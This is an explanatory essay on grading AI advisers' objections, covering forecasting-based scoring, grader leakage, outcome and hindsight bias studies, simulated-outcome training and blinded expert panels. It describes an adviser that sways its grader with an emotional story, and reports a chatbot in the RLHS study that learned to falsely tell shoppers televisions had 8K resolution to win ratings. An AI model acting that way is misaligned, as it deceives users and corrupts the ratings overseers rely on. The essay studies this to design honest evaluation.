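Say a grader asks 100 local café owners whether Maya's café will close within two years. The 35 who know about the demolition say yes and the other 65 say no, so a majority vote would predict that the café survives. Those who know realise that most people don't, and predict that 33 percent will say yes. The others predict 13 percent. Prelec's formula takes the geometric average of the predictions, which is 18 percent. "Yes" is therefore almost twice as common as predicted and earns ln(0.35 ÷ 0.18), about 0.66, while "no" earns −0.20. Respondents also earn points for predicting the split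 accurately.

Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* explains that the method treats surprisingly common answers as more likely to be true, and the people who give them as better informed, without anyone having to learn the truth later. But if the demolition is a false rumour, and the same 35 owners believe it and know that few others have heard it, every number in the example stays the same and the method still favours the rumour. The theory excludes such cases by assuming that people start from the same beliefs and interpret evidence correctly. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and others in which the serum made people more honest in online surveys, but people who believe a false rumour can report it honestly.

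The method also needs many respondents who know something about the plan, and this version produces a yes or no, but Maya needs a probability.

### Letting later forecasters settle the score

Another approach lets later forecasters check what the adviser found. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have people forecast one after another, each seeing all the earlier forecasts and adding what they know. After every forecast, a random draw may end the process. The last forecast then stands in for the truth. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and everyone else receives

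*r* × ln(*q* ÷ *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*₀)),

where *q* is the person's forecast, *q*₀ is the one before it and *r* is the last one. This is the improvement in the logarithmic score, averaged as if the event had probability *r*. Suppose the chance of closure stands at 50 percent and Maya's adviser moves it to 70.

| What settles the score | The adviser's payment |
|---|---|
| Last forecast is 90% | 0.25 |
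| Last forecast is 70% | 0.08 |
| Last forecast is 50% | −0.09 |
| The café actually closes | 0.34 |
| The café actually survives | −0.51 |

An honest adviser can't predict whether later forecasters will go above or below its 70 percent. If it expected them to discover good news about the café, it should already have lowered its figure. It therefore expects the last forecast to average 70 percent, and under that condition honesty gives it the best expected score. An adviser that knows about the demolition would move the forecast from 50 to 90 percent. Later forecasters could look up the application, and if the last forecast is also 90 percent, the adviser scores 0.37.

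Enough forecasters have to report after the adviser before the last forecast is used to score it. Payments are larger when the final forecast is close to 0 or 100 percent, so an adviser would gain by exaggerating if the next person simply believed it and that person's forecast determined its score. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the adviser's influence on the final forecast fades as later forecasters add independent evidence. By their formula, if each person has one clue that is right 70 percent of the time, 45 later forecasters are enough to guarantee that the final forecast the adviser expects is within one percentage point of its true belief, whatever it reports. If the clues are right 90 percent of the time, 11 are enough.

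The proof requires the clues to be independent once the outcome is fixed, so 45 people who all read the same lease would not count as 45 clues. The scheme handles laziness better than scoring by plain agreement, because someone who repeats the previous forecast doesn't improve it and so earns nothing. But Srinivasan and colleagues offer only theory, and name experiments as the most important next step.

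### Using AI forecasters as the reference group

Finding dozens of skilled people to study one café is impractical. Alexander estimates that a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, while an AI system can answer almost at once. It is unclear whether a group of AI systems is accurate and independent enough to replace human forecasters.

AI forecasters' accuracy has improved quickly. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recount that in 2023 GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering "50 percent" to every question. In 2024 an ensemble of twelve language models was statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 people. But that comparison used only 31 questions, according to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The Metaculus contests are more convincing evidence of improvement. Wilson reports that the best bots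 trailed professional forecasters by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, before that summer's near-tie.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that AI has reached parity with superforecasters, because the finding relies on a human baseline from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the baseline's limitation. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports a Brier score of 0.039 for superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, against 0.059 for the best AI. Those figures date from around April 2026, before the institute's July report.

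Scores on market questions may also be poor evidence of how well a forecaster would judge a café. Forecasters on that benchmark receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the forecasters with enough results to test did worse than that price, and that none reliably beat it. Copying the price would have been a good strategy, but there is no market price for questions about Maya's café.

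On ordinary forecasting questions, a selected group of AI systems is now accurate enough to be a useful reference. Selection is essential. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, compared with 0.26 for the top ten. Maya's question is conditional, though, and AI systems have a weaker record on conditional questions.

The bigger problem is that the models' errors may not be independent. Suppose each model's forecast is typically off by ten percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, averaging ten models reduces the typical error to about three points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten models reduces it only to eight points, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 7.7. The calculation about 50 people finding a hidden fact also fails for 50 copies of one model, because they may all run the same search and miss the same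 document.

Suppose every model in the group forecasts 70 percent when the evidence supports 50. Comparing the forecasts with each other can't reveal this error. An adviser that also forecasts 70 gets a perfect score for a false alarm that costs Maya 15,000 dollars on average, while an adviser that correctly forecasts 50 gets a penalty of 0.04.

The grader can check the group for bias by testing it on cafés with known results. With 400 cafés, a closure rate near 50 percent would be accurate to within about five points, so a 20-point bias would be obvious. This test wouldn't show whether the group is also biased about the kinds of café that people are usually talked out of opening. The grader should leave the adviser's own model out of the group, since it would probably repeat its own mistakes.

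### Keeping the adviser out of its own grade

Showing the reference group the adviser's evidence protects an adviser that is right when everyone else is wrong, but it also lets the adviser try to persuade its graders. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, separates two effects of advice. Advice is meant to influence Maya's decision, and it should influence the label, which is the result or judgment the grader scores it against, only through that decision.

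Suppose the evidence supports a 50 percent chance that the café will close, and an LLM grader labels it "would close" or "would survive". Without reading the objection, the grader chooses "would close" half the time, so an adviser that says 50 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Another adviser says 70 percent and adds a moving story about a couple who lost their house over a café. If the story makes the grader choose "would close" 70 percent of the time, that adviser's expected score improves to 0.21, even though it overstated the risk.

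Della Penna proves that honest advice remains the best policy if

honesty margin > outside gain + 2 × payment range × leakage.

The honesty margin is the gap between the reward for honest advice and the reward for the best-rewarded dishonest alternative when the label is clean. The outside gain is whatever the adviser gets from the decision itself, such as a user who stays longer because the AI agreed with them. Leakage is the most that the probability of any verdict differs between the actual label and the clean one. It includes fixed bias as well as persuasion, because an adviser can pander to a grader that predicts every café will fail. The factor of two is needed because leakage can lower the reward for honesty and raise the reward for dishonesty at the same time.

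With payments from 0 to 1, an honesty margin of 0.15 and an outside gain of 0.05, the guarantee holds only while leakage is below five percentage points. The moving story caused leakage of 20 points. Bigger rewards can outweigh an outside gain, but they can't make up for a label that leaks badly, because they also raise the profit from manipulation.

Random audits help. If leakage is ten points in this example, they guarantee honesty when the grader uses a clean label for more than half of the objections and the adviser can't predict or influence which ones are chosen. For a café that never opens, the closest substitute for a clean label is a forecast from a group that has seen the checked facts but not the objection.

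Paying advisers according to a conclusion they helped to reach can also weaken their incentive to be honest, even without persuasion, because one report rarely changes a large group's conclusion. In Della Penna's model, with eleven advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time about the same fact, an adviser earns at most 0.10 more by being honest than by lying if everyone's pay depends on the shared conclusion. The gain is 0.32 if the grader instead compares each adviser with the majority of the other ten. With 101 advisers, the gain is practically zero under the shared conclusion and 0.40 when each adviser is compared with the majority of the others.

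Giving the grader its own prompt is not enough to make it independent of the adviser. Della Penna notes that two prompts to one model can share biases, and cites evidence that language models favour their own text. To test whether an objection's style leaks into its label, a grader can rewrite the objection in a flatter or more emotional style, keep the facts the same, and see whether the label changes. A change shows leakage, but even if the label stays the same, some other rewording might change it.

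The safest procedure is to show the reference group only the facts in the objection that someone has checked. But when the adviser's contribution is an argument, this leaves it out. For example, three cafés on one street could mean too much competition or plenty of customers, and the adviser may have worked out which. A grader can have someone else restate that argument in plain words and show it to the group, with the strongest reply beside it, before the group forecasts.

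## Experiments on graders who know the outcome

A result can't sway someone who grades an objection before it is known. But people often grade advice afterwards, when a user complains or a developer reviews old conversations. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much knowing the result changes people's view of a decision, and some have tested ways to prevent this effect.

### One operation, two endings

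In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate a series of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died.

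The decision to operate looks reasonable, because the man could expect ten more years in pain without the operation and had a 92 percent chance of about 15 better years with it. The students rated the physician's thinking from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

Each student rated both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, and published their analysis plan before collecting the data. Each of their 692 online participants read only one version and had to answer questions about it correctly, including one about the 8 percent risk, before rating the decision.

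| Who decided | Average rating, operation succeeds | Average rating, operation fails | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These are large effects by the usual standards of psychology, though they come from a single medical story. Nobody in either study rated the decision without being told the outcome, so we can't tell how much success raises the ratings and how much failure lowers them.

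Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether the result should count when judging a decision. Seven said no, but the result still biased their ratings. In the larger study, only 44 people said it shouldn't count, and even they gave ratings 0.75 points higher after a success. Most of the others thought it should count, so if a developer hires untrained people to grade old advice, they may deliberately judge it by its results.

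The participants might also have suspected that the physician knew more about the patient than the story told them. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where the decision maker could not have known more than the participants did. A man chooses between 200 dollars for certain and an 80 percent chance of 300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

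The result of the option he turned down also influenced their ratings. When he took the safe 200 dollars, they rated his decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid 300. The same could happen when graders judge an objection that Maya heeds. If she keeps her job and a stranger opens a café in the same premises, graders will probably think better of the adviser if the stranger fails.

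Outcomes also affect whom people trust. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine another student drawing cards for them both, with each of them winning 20 dollars for a red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one condition, the other student drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests the unknown deck is a poor one, but not after a red card. When both cards were red, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let that student choose for them and one became less willing. When both were black, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Someone who picks an AI adviser because its last two warnings came true may be making the same mistake.

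### Risks look larger after the event

Graders in those experiments knew the exact odds, but a grader looking at Maya's café has to estimate them, and knowing the result distorts the estimate. Baruch Fischhoff showed this in a 1975 study that Baron and Hershey describe. He gave people an account of a situation and asked some of them how likely various outcomes were. He told the others which outcome had happened and asked what someone who didn't know would have said. The second group gave that outcome a higher probability than the first group did. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the account people considered relevant. A grader who knows that the café closed may likewise decide that the three rival cafés on the street were the crucial fact.

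*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) reports an experiment that resembles Maya's case because it gave people an explicit threshold. Stanford students heard half an hour of evidence about a city's new drawbridge. The city could pay 100,000 dollars a year for an operator who would work through the winter and raise the bridge if debris threatened to cause a flood. A flood would do a million dollars in damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent. One group acted as planners deciding whether to hire the operator. Another acted as jurors after a flood and were told to judge the risk on the information the city had at the time.

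Six of the 25 planners (24 percent) wanted the operator, but 15 of the 26 jurors (58 percent) held the city liable for not having one.

The samples were small, and a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame in a way that a planning meeting doesn't. Some students may also have settled on a verdict first and then picked a number to fit, since planners who favoured the operator and people judging afterwards who found the city liable gave similar average estimates of the risk, about 16 and 18 percent. Kamin and Rachlinski add that the planners may have been wrong, since people might underestimate a danger that has never materialised. Grading without the result removes one bias, but the grader's estimate can still be wrong.

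Professional training doesn't seem to stop reviewers from being influenced by the outcome. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had 112 anaesthetists review 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When a permanent injury replaced a temporary one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

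Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) gave 84 German judges a criminal case and told only some of them about the harm that followed. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, the judges who knew of the harm thought it more foreseeable, and for that reason found negligence more often. The judges had one to eight years of trial experience, so the result may not hold for senior ones. Oeberst and Goeckenjan think expertise doesn't help because hindsight bias comes from careful thought. People who want to understand why something happened look for the facts that led up to it and give little weight to facts that pointed the other way.

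### Two routes from the result to the grade

A bad result could lower a grade indirectly, by making the risk look larger (hindsight bias), or directly (outcome bias). Kneer and Skoczeń separated these two effects in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants (*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*). In their main story, a strawberry farmer spends her budget on new kitchens for her workers' lodgings instead of on temporary flood barriers. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children.

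Participants who read about the deaths blamed the farmer more. In Kneer and Skoczeń's statistical analysis, this was because they thought she had less reason to expect a dry year, and so thought her more negligent. Once Kneer and Skoczeń accounted for those two judgments, the outcome had no significant remaining effect on blame. But about two thirds of its effect on how much punishment participants thought she deserved did not pass through perceived risk or negligence.

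Another group saw a lucky farmer and an unlucky one side by side. Most rated the two women equally negligent and equally to blame, but only about half thought they deserved the same punishment. So most people seem to think harm shouldn't affect blame once they can see that luck is the only difference, but many still seem to think it justifies more punishment.

This seems to conflict with the heart study, in which participants were told the risk was 8 percent and still marked the physician down. But Baron and Hershey concede that people may not believe the probabilities they are given. Kneer and Skoczeń found signs of this in an experiment where over half of the participants put the risk of a flood higher than the 5 percent an expert witness had stated. The roulette gambles are therefore the best evidence that results also affect grades directly, because the odds of a fair wheel are hard to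 doubt.

A developer can find out which error a grader is making by asking for the probability and the verdict separately. Hindsight bias appears as a higher probability than uninformed graders give, and outcome bias as a verdict that the grader's own probability doesn't support. Wording also matters, because knowing the result can influence the answer to "Was the chance of closure above 60 percent on the evidence that day?" less than the answer to "How serious was the adviser's mistake?", which prompts people to think about punishment.

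### What reduces the bias

Telling people to ignore the result does very little. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, the judge warned a third group of students that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways the events might have gone differently. In that group, 56 percent found the city liable, compared with 58 percent without the warning. Earlier researchers had urged people to work harder at the task and rewarded them for unbiased answers, but neither helped.

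Kneer and Skoczeń tested three other remedies on the flood story. The table gives the gap between judgments of the lucky and the unlucky farmer, in standard deviations.

| Remedy | Estimated risk | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Participants estimate the risk before learning the result, then again afterwards | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Participants read both possible endings, then learn which one happened | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
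| An expert witness puts the risk at 5 percent | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Reading both endings and hearing from an expert worked well, and did so again in a second story about a driver speeding through an intersection. Reading both endings may succeed where the judge's warning failed because it shows people the alternative ending. Kamin and Rachlinski suspected that their students never imagined an alternative, and noted that participants in successful studies had to write down reasons things might have turned out differently.

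In the experiment, estimating the risk first didn't stop people's estimates from drifting when they estimated it again after learning the result. A grader of AI advice doesn't need a second estimate. If someone records Maya's chance of closure as 45 percent before she opens, that figure can decide the grade two years later, even if the grader has come to feel differently about it.

Kneer and Skoczeń warn that an expert's estimate influences the verdict so much that courts should be strict about whose estimates they hear. The same applies to Maya's café. If an expert wrongly said 70 percent instead of 50, everyone who relied on that figure would mistake a false alarm for a sound objection.

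The most thorough remedy is to hide the result from the grader. This is difficult in a courtroom, because the lawsuit itself reveals that harm occurred, and German law rules it out for negligence trials. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest that courts could at least give expert witnesses only what the defendant knew at the time, unless the case is already famous. Hiding the result is much easier with AI advice. Maya's conversation with the adviser ended before her café opened, so a blinded panel can read the whole transcript without learning what happened next.

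### When a result is fair evidence

A grader may still have reason to consider results. Baron and Hershey themselves say that a result can be good evidence about a decision when the person judging it doesn't know what the decision maker knew, especially if the decision maker has a reason to hide it. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that American courts are too quick to exclude such evidence.

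The essay begins with *Sherrod v. Berry*, a case in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. The officer said the driver moved as if going for a weapon, but the driver turned out to be unarmed. Most of the appeals judges held that the jury shouldn't hear that he was unarmed, because the officer couldn't have known it when he fired. The dissenters replied that it could help the jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer. They have a good point, because the missing gun is evidence about what the officer saw, even though it can't show what he knew.

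Bayes' rule gives the size of the legitimate effect. The grader multiplies the odds that the objection was sound by the probability of the result if it was sound, divided by the probability of the result if it wasn't. Suppose, as before, that the evidence supported a 70 percent chance of closure if the objection was sound and a 40 percent chance if it wasn't. A closure then multiplies the odds by 70 ÷ 40, or 1.75, and survival multiplies them by 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5.

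| Grader's confidence that the objection was sound | After the café closes | After the café survives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 11% |
| 50% | 64% | 33% |
| 80% | 88% | 67% |
| 95% | 97% | 90% |

One closure should therefore move an undecided grader by 14 percentage points and a confident one hardly at all. No grader in this table goes from thinking the objection probably unsound to thinking it probably sound, although someone who started just below 50 percent could. More results should move a grader further. If the adviser made ten such objections, all sound or all unsound, and seven of the ten cafés closed, an undecided grader should be about 86 percent sure that the objections were sound.

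Why the café closed also matters. *Hindsight Evidence* contrasts a surgical sponge left inside a patient, which hardly ever happens without negligence, with a heart attack after surgery, which often happens without it. Suppose the adviser warned Maya that there would be too few customers. If the warning was sound, the café had a 60 percent chance of closing for lack of customers and a 10 percent chance of closing for an unrelated reason. If the warning was unsound, the chances were 30 and 10 percent. A closure for lack of customers then doubles the odds that the warning was sound. A closure for an unrelated reason, such as the council digging up the street, is equally likely either way, so it should not change the grade.

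An outcome should change a grade only if it gives the grader new information. Once the grader has established that the evidence supported 40 percent, a closure can't change that. The people rating the roulette gambles already had all the relevant information, so any effect of the outcome on their ratings was an error. The anaesthetists were less clearly wrong, because a reviewer might reasonably suspect that a permanent injury resulted from some failure missing from the notes.

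In the drawbridge case, it is easy to confuse whether the city should have hired an operator with whether it should hire one now. Suppose a juror thinks there is a one in four chance that the river floods in 15 percent of years and a three in four chance that it floods in 5 percent. The average is 7.5 percent, so the city was right not to hire an operator. After one flood, Bayes' rule makes the two rates equally likely, and the average rises to 10 percent. The juror should now be undecided about hiring an operator for next winter. But the city had to decide before the flood, when the risk on the available evidence was 7.5 percent.

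Results usually add less when grading AI advice than they do in court, because a transcript records everything that Maya and the adviser told each other, whereas the jury in *Sherrod* had only witnesses' accounts of what had happened. But the transcript doesn't show what the model had learned in training about cafés or about her town. If an adviser's warnings keep coming true although nothing in the conversations seems to justify them, it may have information that the graders lack, and they should take that track record seriously.

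### Training advisers on simulated results

One experiment with AI systems seems to support judging by results. AI developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, note that people usually give these ratings straight after the conversation, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by making the user too optimistic. They instead collected ratings after simulating what the user would do and how it would turn out.

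In the main test, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see which products have the feature, but the shopper can't. During training, a larger language model played the shopper and supplied the ratings. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Its ratings rose throughout training while the shoppers' actual benefit fell.

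Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the finished chatbots. They measured benefit as −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
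| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users were equally happy with both chatbots at first and learned only from the result which one had misled them. This is consistent with the bias experiments because people learned different things from the results. Whether a television has 8K resolution isn't a matter of luck. The chatbot had the answer during the conversation and the shopper didn't, so the result showed what information the adviser had, which is the use of results that Baron and Hershey defend. The physician's patient, by contrast, died of a risk that the raters already knew about. Judging without hindsight also worked worse for the shoppers, whose immediate ratings depended on what the chatbot had told them, than for a planner in the drawbridge study, who had heard both sides.

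Maya's café depends on luck, but training can average luck out, which a single grade can't do. Suppose the café has a 40 percent chance of closing, and a simulator runs it thousands of times, rating the adviser by what Maya gains or loses. Advice to open gets a bad rating in 40 percent of the runs, but training favours it because it leaves Maya 30,000 dollars better off on average than keeping her job.

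But the simulator has to be right about cafés. Liang and colleagues argue correctly that its mistakes give the adviser no reason to deceive, because they don't depend on what the adviser tells the person. The mistakes can still teach the adviser to give bad advice, though. If 70 percent of cafés close in the simulator when the real figure is 40 percent, opening one appears to lose 15,000 dollars on average, and the adviser will learn to give false warnings without trying to deceive anyone.

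In the user study, too, people learned whether a product met their needs only if they bought it, so a shopper whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good television never found out. A simulator could supply the missing feedback by estimating how Maya's café would have done even when she keeps her job, though the estimate would again be only as good as the simulator's model of cafés.

### Language models as graders

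The experiments above on outcome bias and hindsight bias tested people. Liang and colleagues used a language model to rate advice after a result, but they didn't check whether good or bad luck changed its ratings of identical advice. So it has not been established whether current models show outcome bias when they grade personal advice.

We might expect LLM graders to show some outcome bias because they learn from human writing, which is full of people judging decisions by how they turned out. LLM graders can also respond strongly to other information in the prompt. In the study by Kempermann and colleagues, the grader responded strongly to a profile of the user. That was reasonable because the profile was relevant, but a grader might react to news of a closure in the same way.

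A developer could test this with the method Aiyer and colleagues used on people. The developer would give a model the same transcript with three endings (the café closes, the café survives, no ending). Each time, the model would estimate how likely it was, as of the day of the advice, that the café would close, and give a verdict on the objection. Comparing the answers with those for the version without an ending would show whether knowing about success or knowing about failure distorts the model's answers, which the human studies couldn't show. The developer would use a new conversation for each version so that the model couldn't remember and repeat its earlier answer, as the Pennsylvania students did.

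The same test could check whether graders overlook bad reasoning when the outcome supports the adviser. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of closure at 50 percent, claims that the café would therefore lose 15,000 dollars on average, and tells Maya to keep her job. At 50 percent the café would gain 15,000 dollars on average, so the objection rests on an arithmetic mistake. If the grader finds the mistake 80 percent of the time when the café survives but 70 percent when it closes, knowing about the closure is making the grader miss errors. Detecting that difference would take about 290 objections with each ending, by the formula used earlier to compare two advisers. A model could grade that many easily, but it would be an enormous job for a human panel.

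Until someone has run such a test on the model in question, it is safer to leave the outcome out of the grader's prompt, including any later message in which Maya tells the adviser how the café is doing.

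## Expert panels that review advice without knowing the result

A grader who will never see how Maya's café would have done can still ask people who know the trade. A blinded panel is a group of reviewers who grade an objection without knowing what happened next. They aren't told because even professionals judge differently once they know the outcome. Medicine has used such panels for decades, and in recent years some have graded AI systems' objections.

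### A procedure borrowed from medicine

In the 1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation and UCLA developed a method for deciding when an operation is worth doing in cases that no clinical trial covers. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch et al., 2001) describes the procedure. A panel of about nine experts reads a summary of the evidence. Each expert separately rates the operation for a long list of patient descriptions, from 1 (its expected harms greatly outweigh its benefits) to 9 (the reverse). The experts then meet, and each sees their own ratings beside the others' anonymous ratings. A moderator focuses the discussion on cases where the ratings differ, and everyone rates again in private.

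The experts do not have to agree. A median rating of 7 to 9 means the operation is appropriate, 1 to 3 means it is inappropriate, and anything in between is uncertain. On a panel of nine, a case also counts as uncertain if at least three experts rate it 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9.

A developer could adapt the method to objections like this:

1. **Freeze the case.** On the day of the advice, someone saves the conversation up to the objection, the documents Maya had, and her answers to any reasonable question the adviser failed to ask.
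2. **Remove the result and the adviser's identity.** An editor cuts later messages, takes out names that a reviewer could look up, and puts the advice into a plain, uniform style.
3. **Mix the cases.** Reviewers who see only advice that someone complained about can guess that it ended badly. The batch should also include randomly chosen cases, some in which the adviser approved the plan or stayed silent.
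4. **Ask for a forecast.** Each reviewer reads about the plan without the objection, writes down the chance of closure, and says which option they would recommend.
5. **Show the objection.** Each reviewer checks its facts and rates it from 1 (clearly wrong to object) to 9 (clearly right).
6. **Discuss and rate again.** The moderator keeps both sets of answers.

Suppose nine reviewers grade the objection to Maya's café.

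| | Forecasts of closure (%) | Ratings of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 45, 50, 50, 62, 65, 68, 70, 75, 85 | 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 9 |
| After discussion | 58, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70, 70, 75, 85 | 4, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 9 |

The median rating is 7 in both rounds. But three reviewers rated the objection 3 or lower in the first round, so the first verdict is "uncertain". The meeting reveals that those three had overlooked the three rival cafés on the street. They revise their answers, and the panel finds the objection sound. The median forecast rises from 65 to 68 percent, just above the range where Maya's rough figures leave the verdict undetermined.

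Discussion can also change minds for worse reasons, such as one reviewer's confidence or seniority. The moderator should therefore record why reviewers changed their minds, because a revision based on a fact in the file deserves more trust than one prompted by a persuasive speech.

### Doctors who override a warning

For decades, hospital software has warned doctors when they order a drug that may interact with another or that the patient's record lists as an allergy. The doctor can then change the order or override the warning. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts and found that doctors overrode 53 percent of them. Reviewers checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged about half of them appropriate. That share ranged from 12 percent for warnings about kidney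 function to 92 percent for warnings about allergies, so an average for the whole system would be a poor estimate for any one kind of warning.

An appropriate override doesn't prove that the warning was a false alarm. A doctor may prescribe the drug anyway but order blood tests to monitor the patient. Maya may open anyway after negotiating a clause that lets her end the lease early. In both cases the warning was useful, and going ahead may still have been right, so a panel should grade the objection and the person's response separately.

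In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Wong and colleagues (2018) compared such verdicts with what happened to patients. Reviewers judged 82 percent of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed about 17 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and about 3 of every 100 appropriate ones, which suggests that reviewers can recognise a risky decision. The gap may be somewhat inflated, though, because reviewers worked from patients' charts and might have judged an override more harshly if they noticed later harm there.

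### An AI that checks clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during the visit. It displays a green tick, a yellow advisory that the clinician may open, or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She says the tool helped her catch something she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

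Few objections can be checked quickly and definitively, so Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) used a panel of physicians in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Penda gave an AI decision-support tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits. The panel's 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. They read the patient's history, test results, diagnosis and treatment, but not what happened afterwards, and nobody told them that the study involved an AI. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

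The error rates below, from the main seven weeks of the study, follow from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

| Part of the visit | Errors per 100 visits without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28 | 19 | 32% |
| Tests | 35 | 31 | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35 | 29 | 16% |
| Treatment | 57 | 49 | 13% |

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. The physicians could judge only what the clinicians wrote down, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end. Some of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, may therefore come from better record-keeping.

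The tool also ran silently for the clinicians who didn't have it, so Penda had a record of warnings that nobody saw. This record made it possible to compare the tool's final verdict on each visit with the physicians' ratings.

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The physicians judged that about a third of the treatments the tool passed contained an error, and that about a third of those it marked red were acceptable. For tests, the error rate did not differ by colour, so the tool's objections to them seem to have been uninformative. Some of the tool's apparent mistakes are probably the physicians' own, because the physicians often disagreed with each other.

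Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. When Penda telephoned eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the tool's group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fewer than four in ten patients answered. Patients' behaviour can be a misleading measure of the quality of care. Those who had received a drug that a physician judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9 percent versus 12.3 percent), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

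### The later trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 9,691 patients at Penda from April to July 2025. The researchers measured whether treatment failed within 14 days, for instance because the patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the AI tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

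The trial could reliably detect only a halving of the failure rate. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admission and death would take more than 100,000 patients.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* bases its claim of better decisions on a panel's judgment. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the tool (the odds were about 1.7 times as high for each). The patients' results are compatible with this. Treatment failed for only about 2 percent of patients, although physicians in the earlier study had found errors in about half of all treatments. Either most of these errors do no harm that shows within two weeks or reviewers call too many things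 errors, and we can't determine which from this trial.

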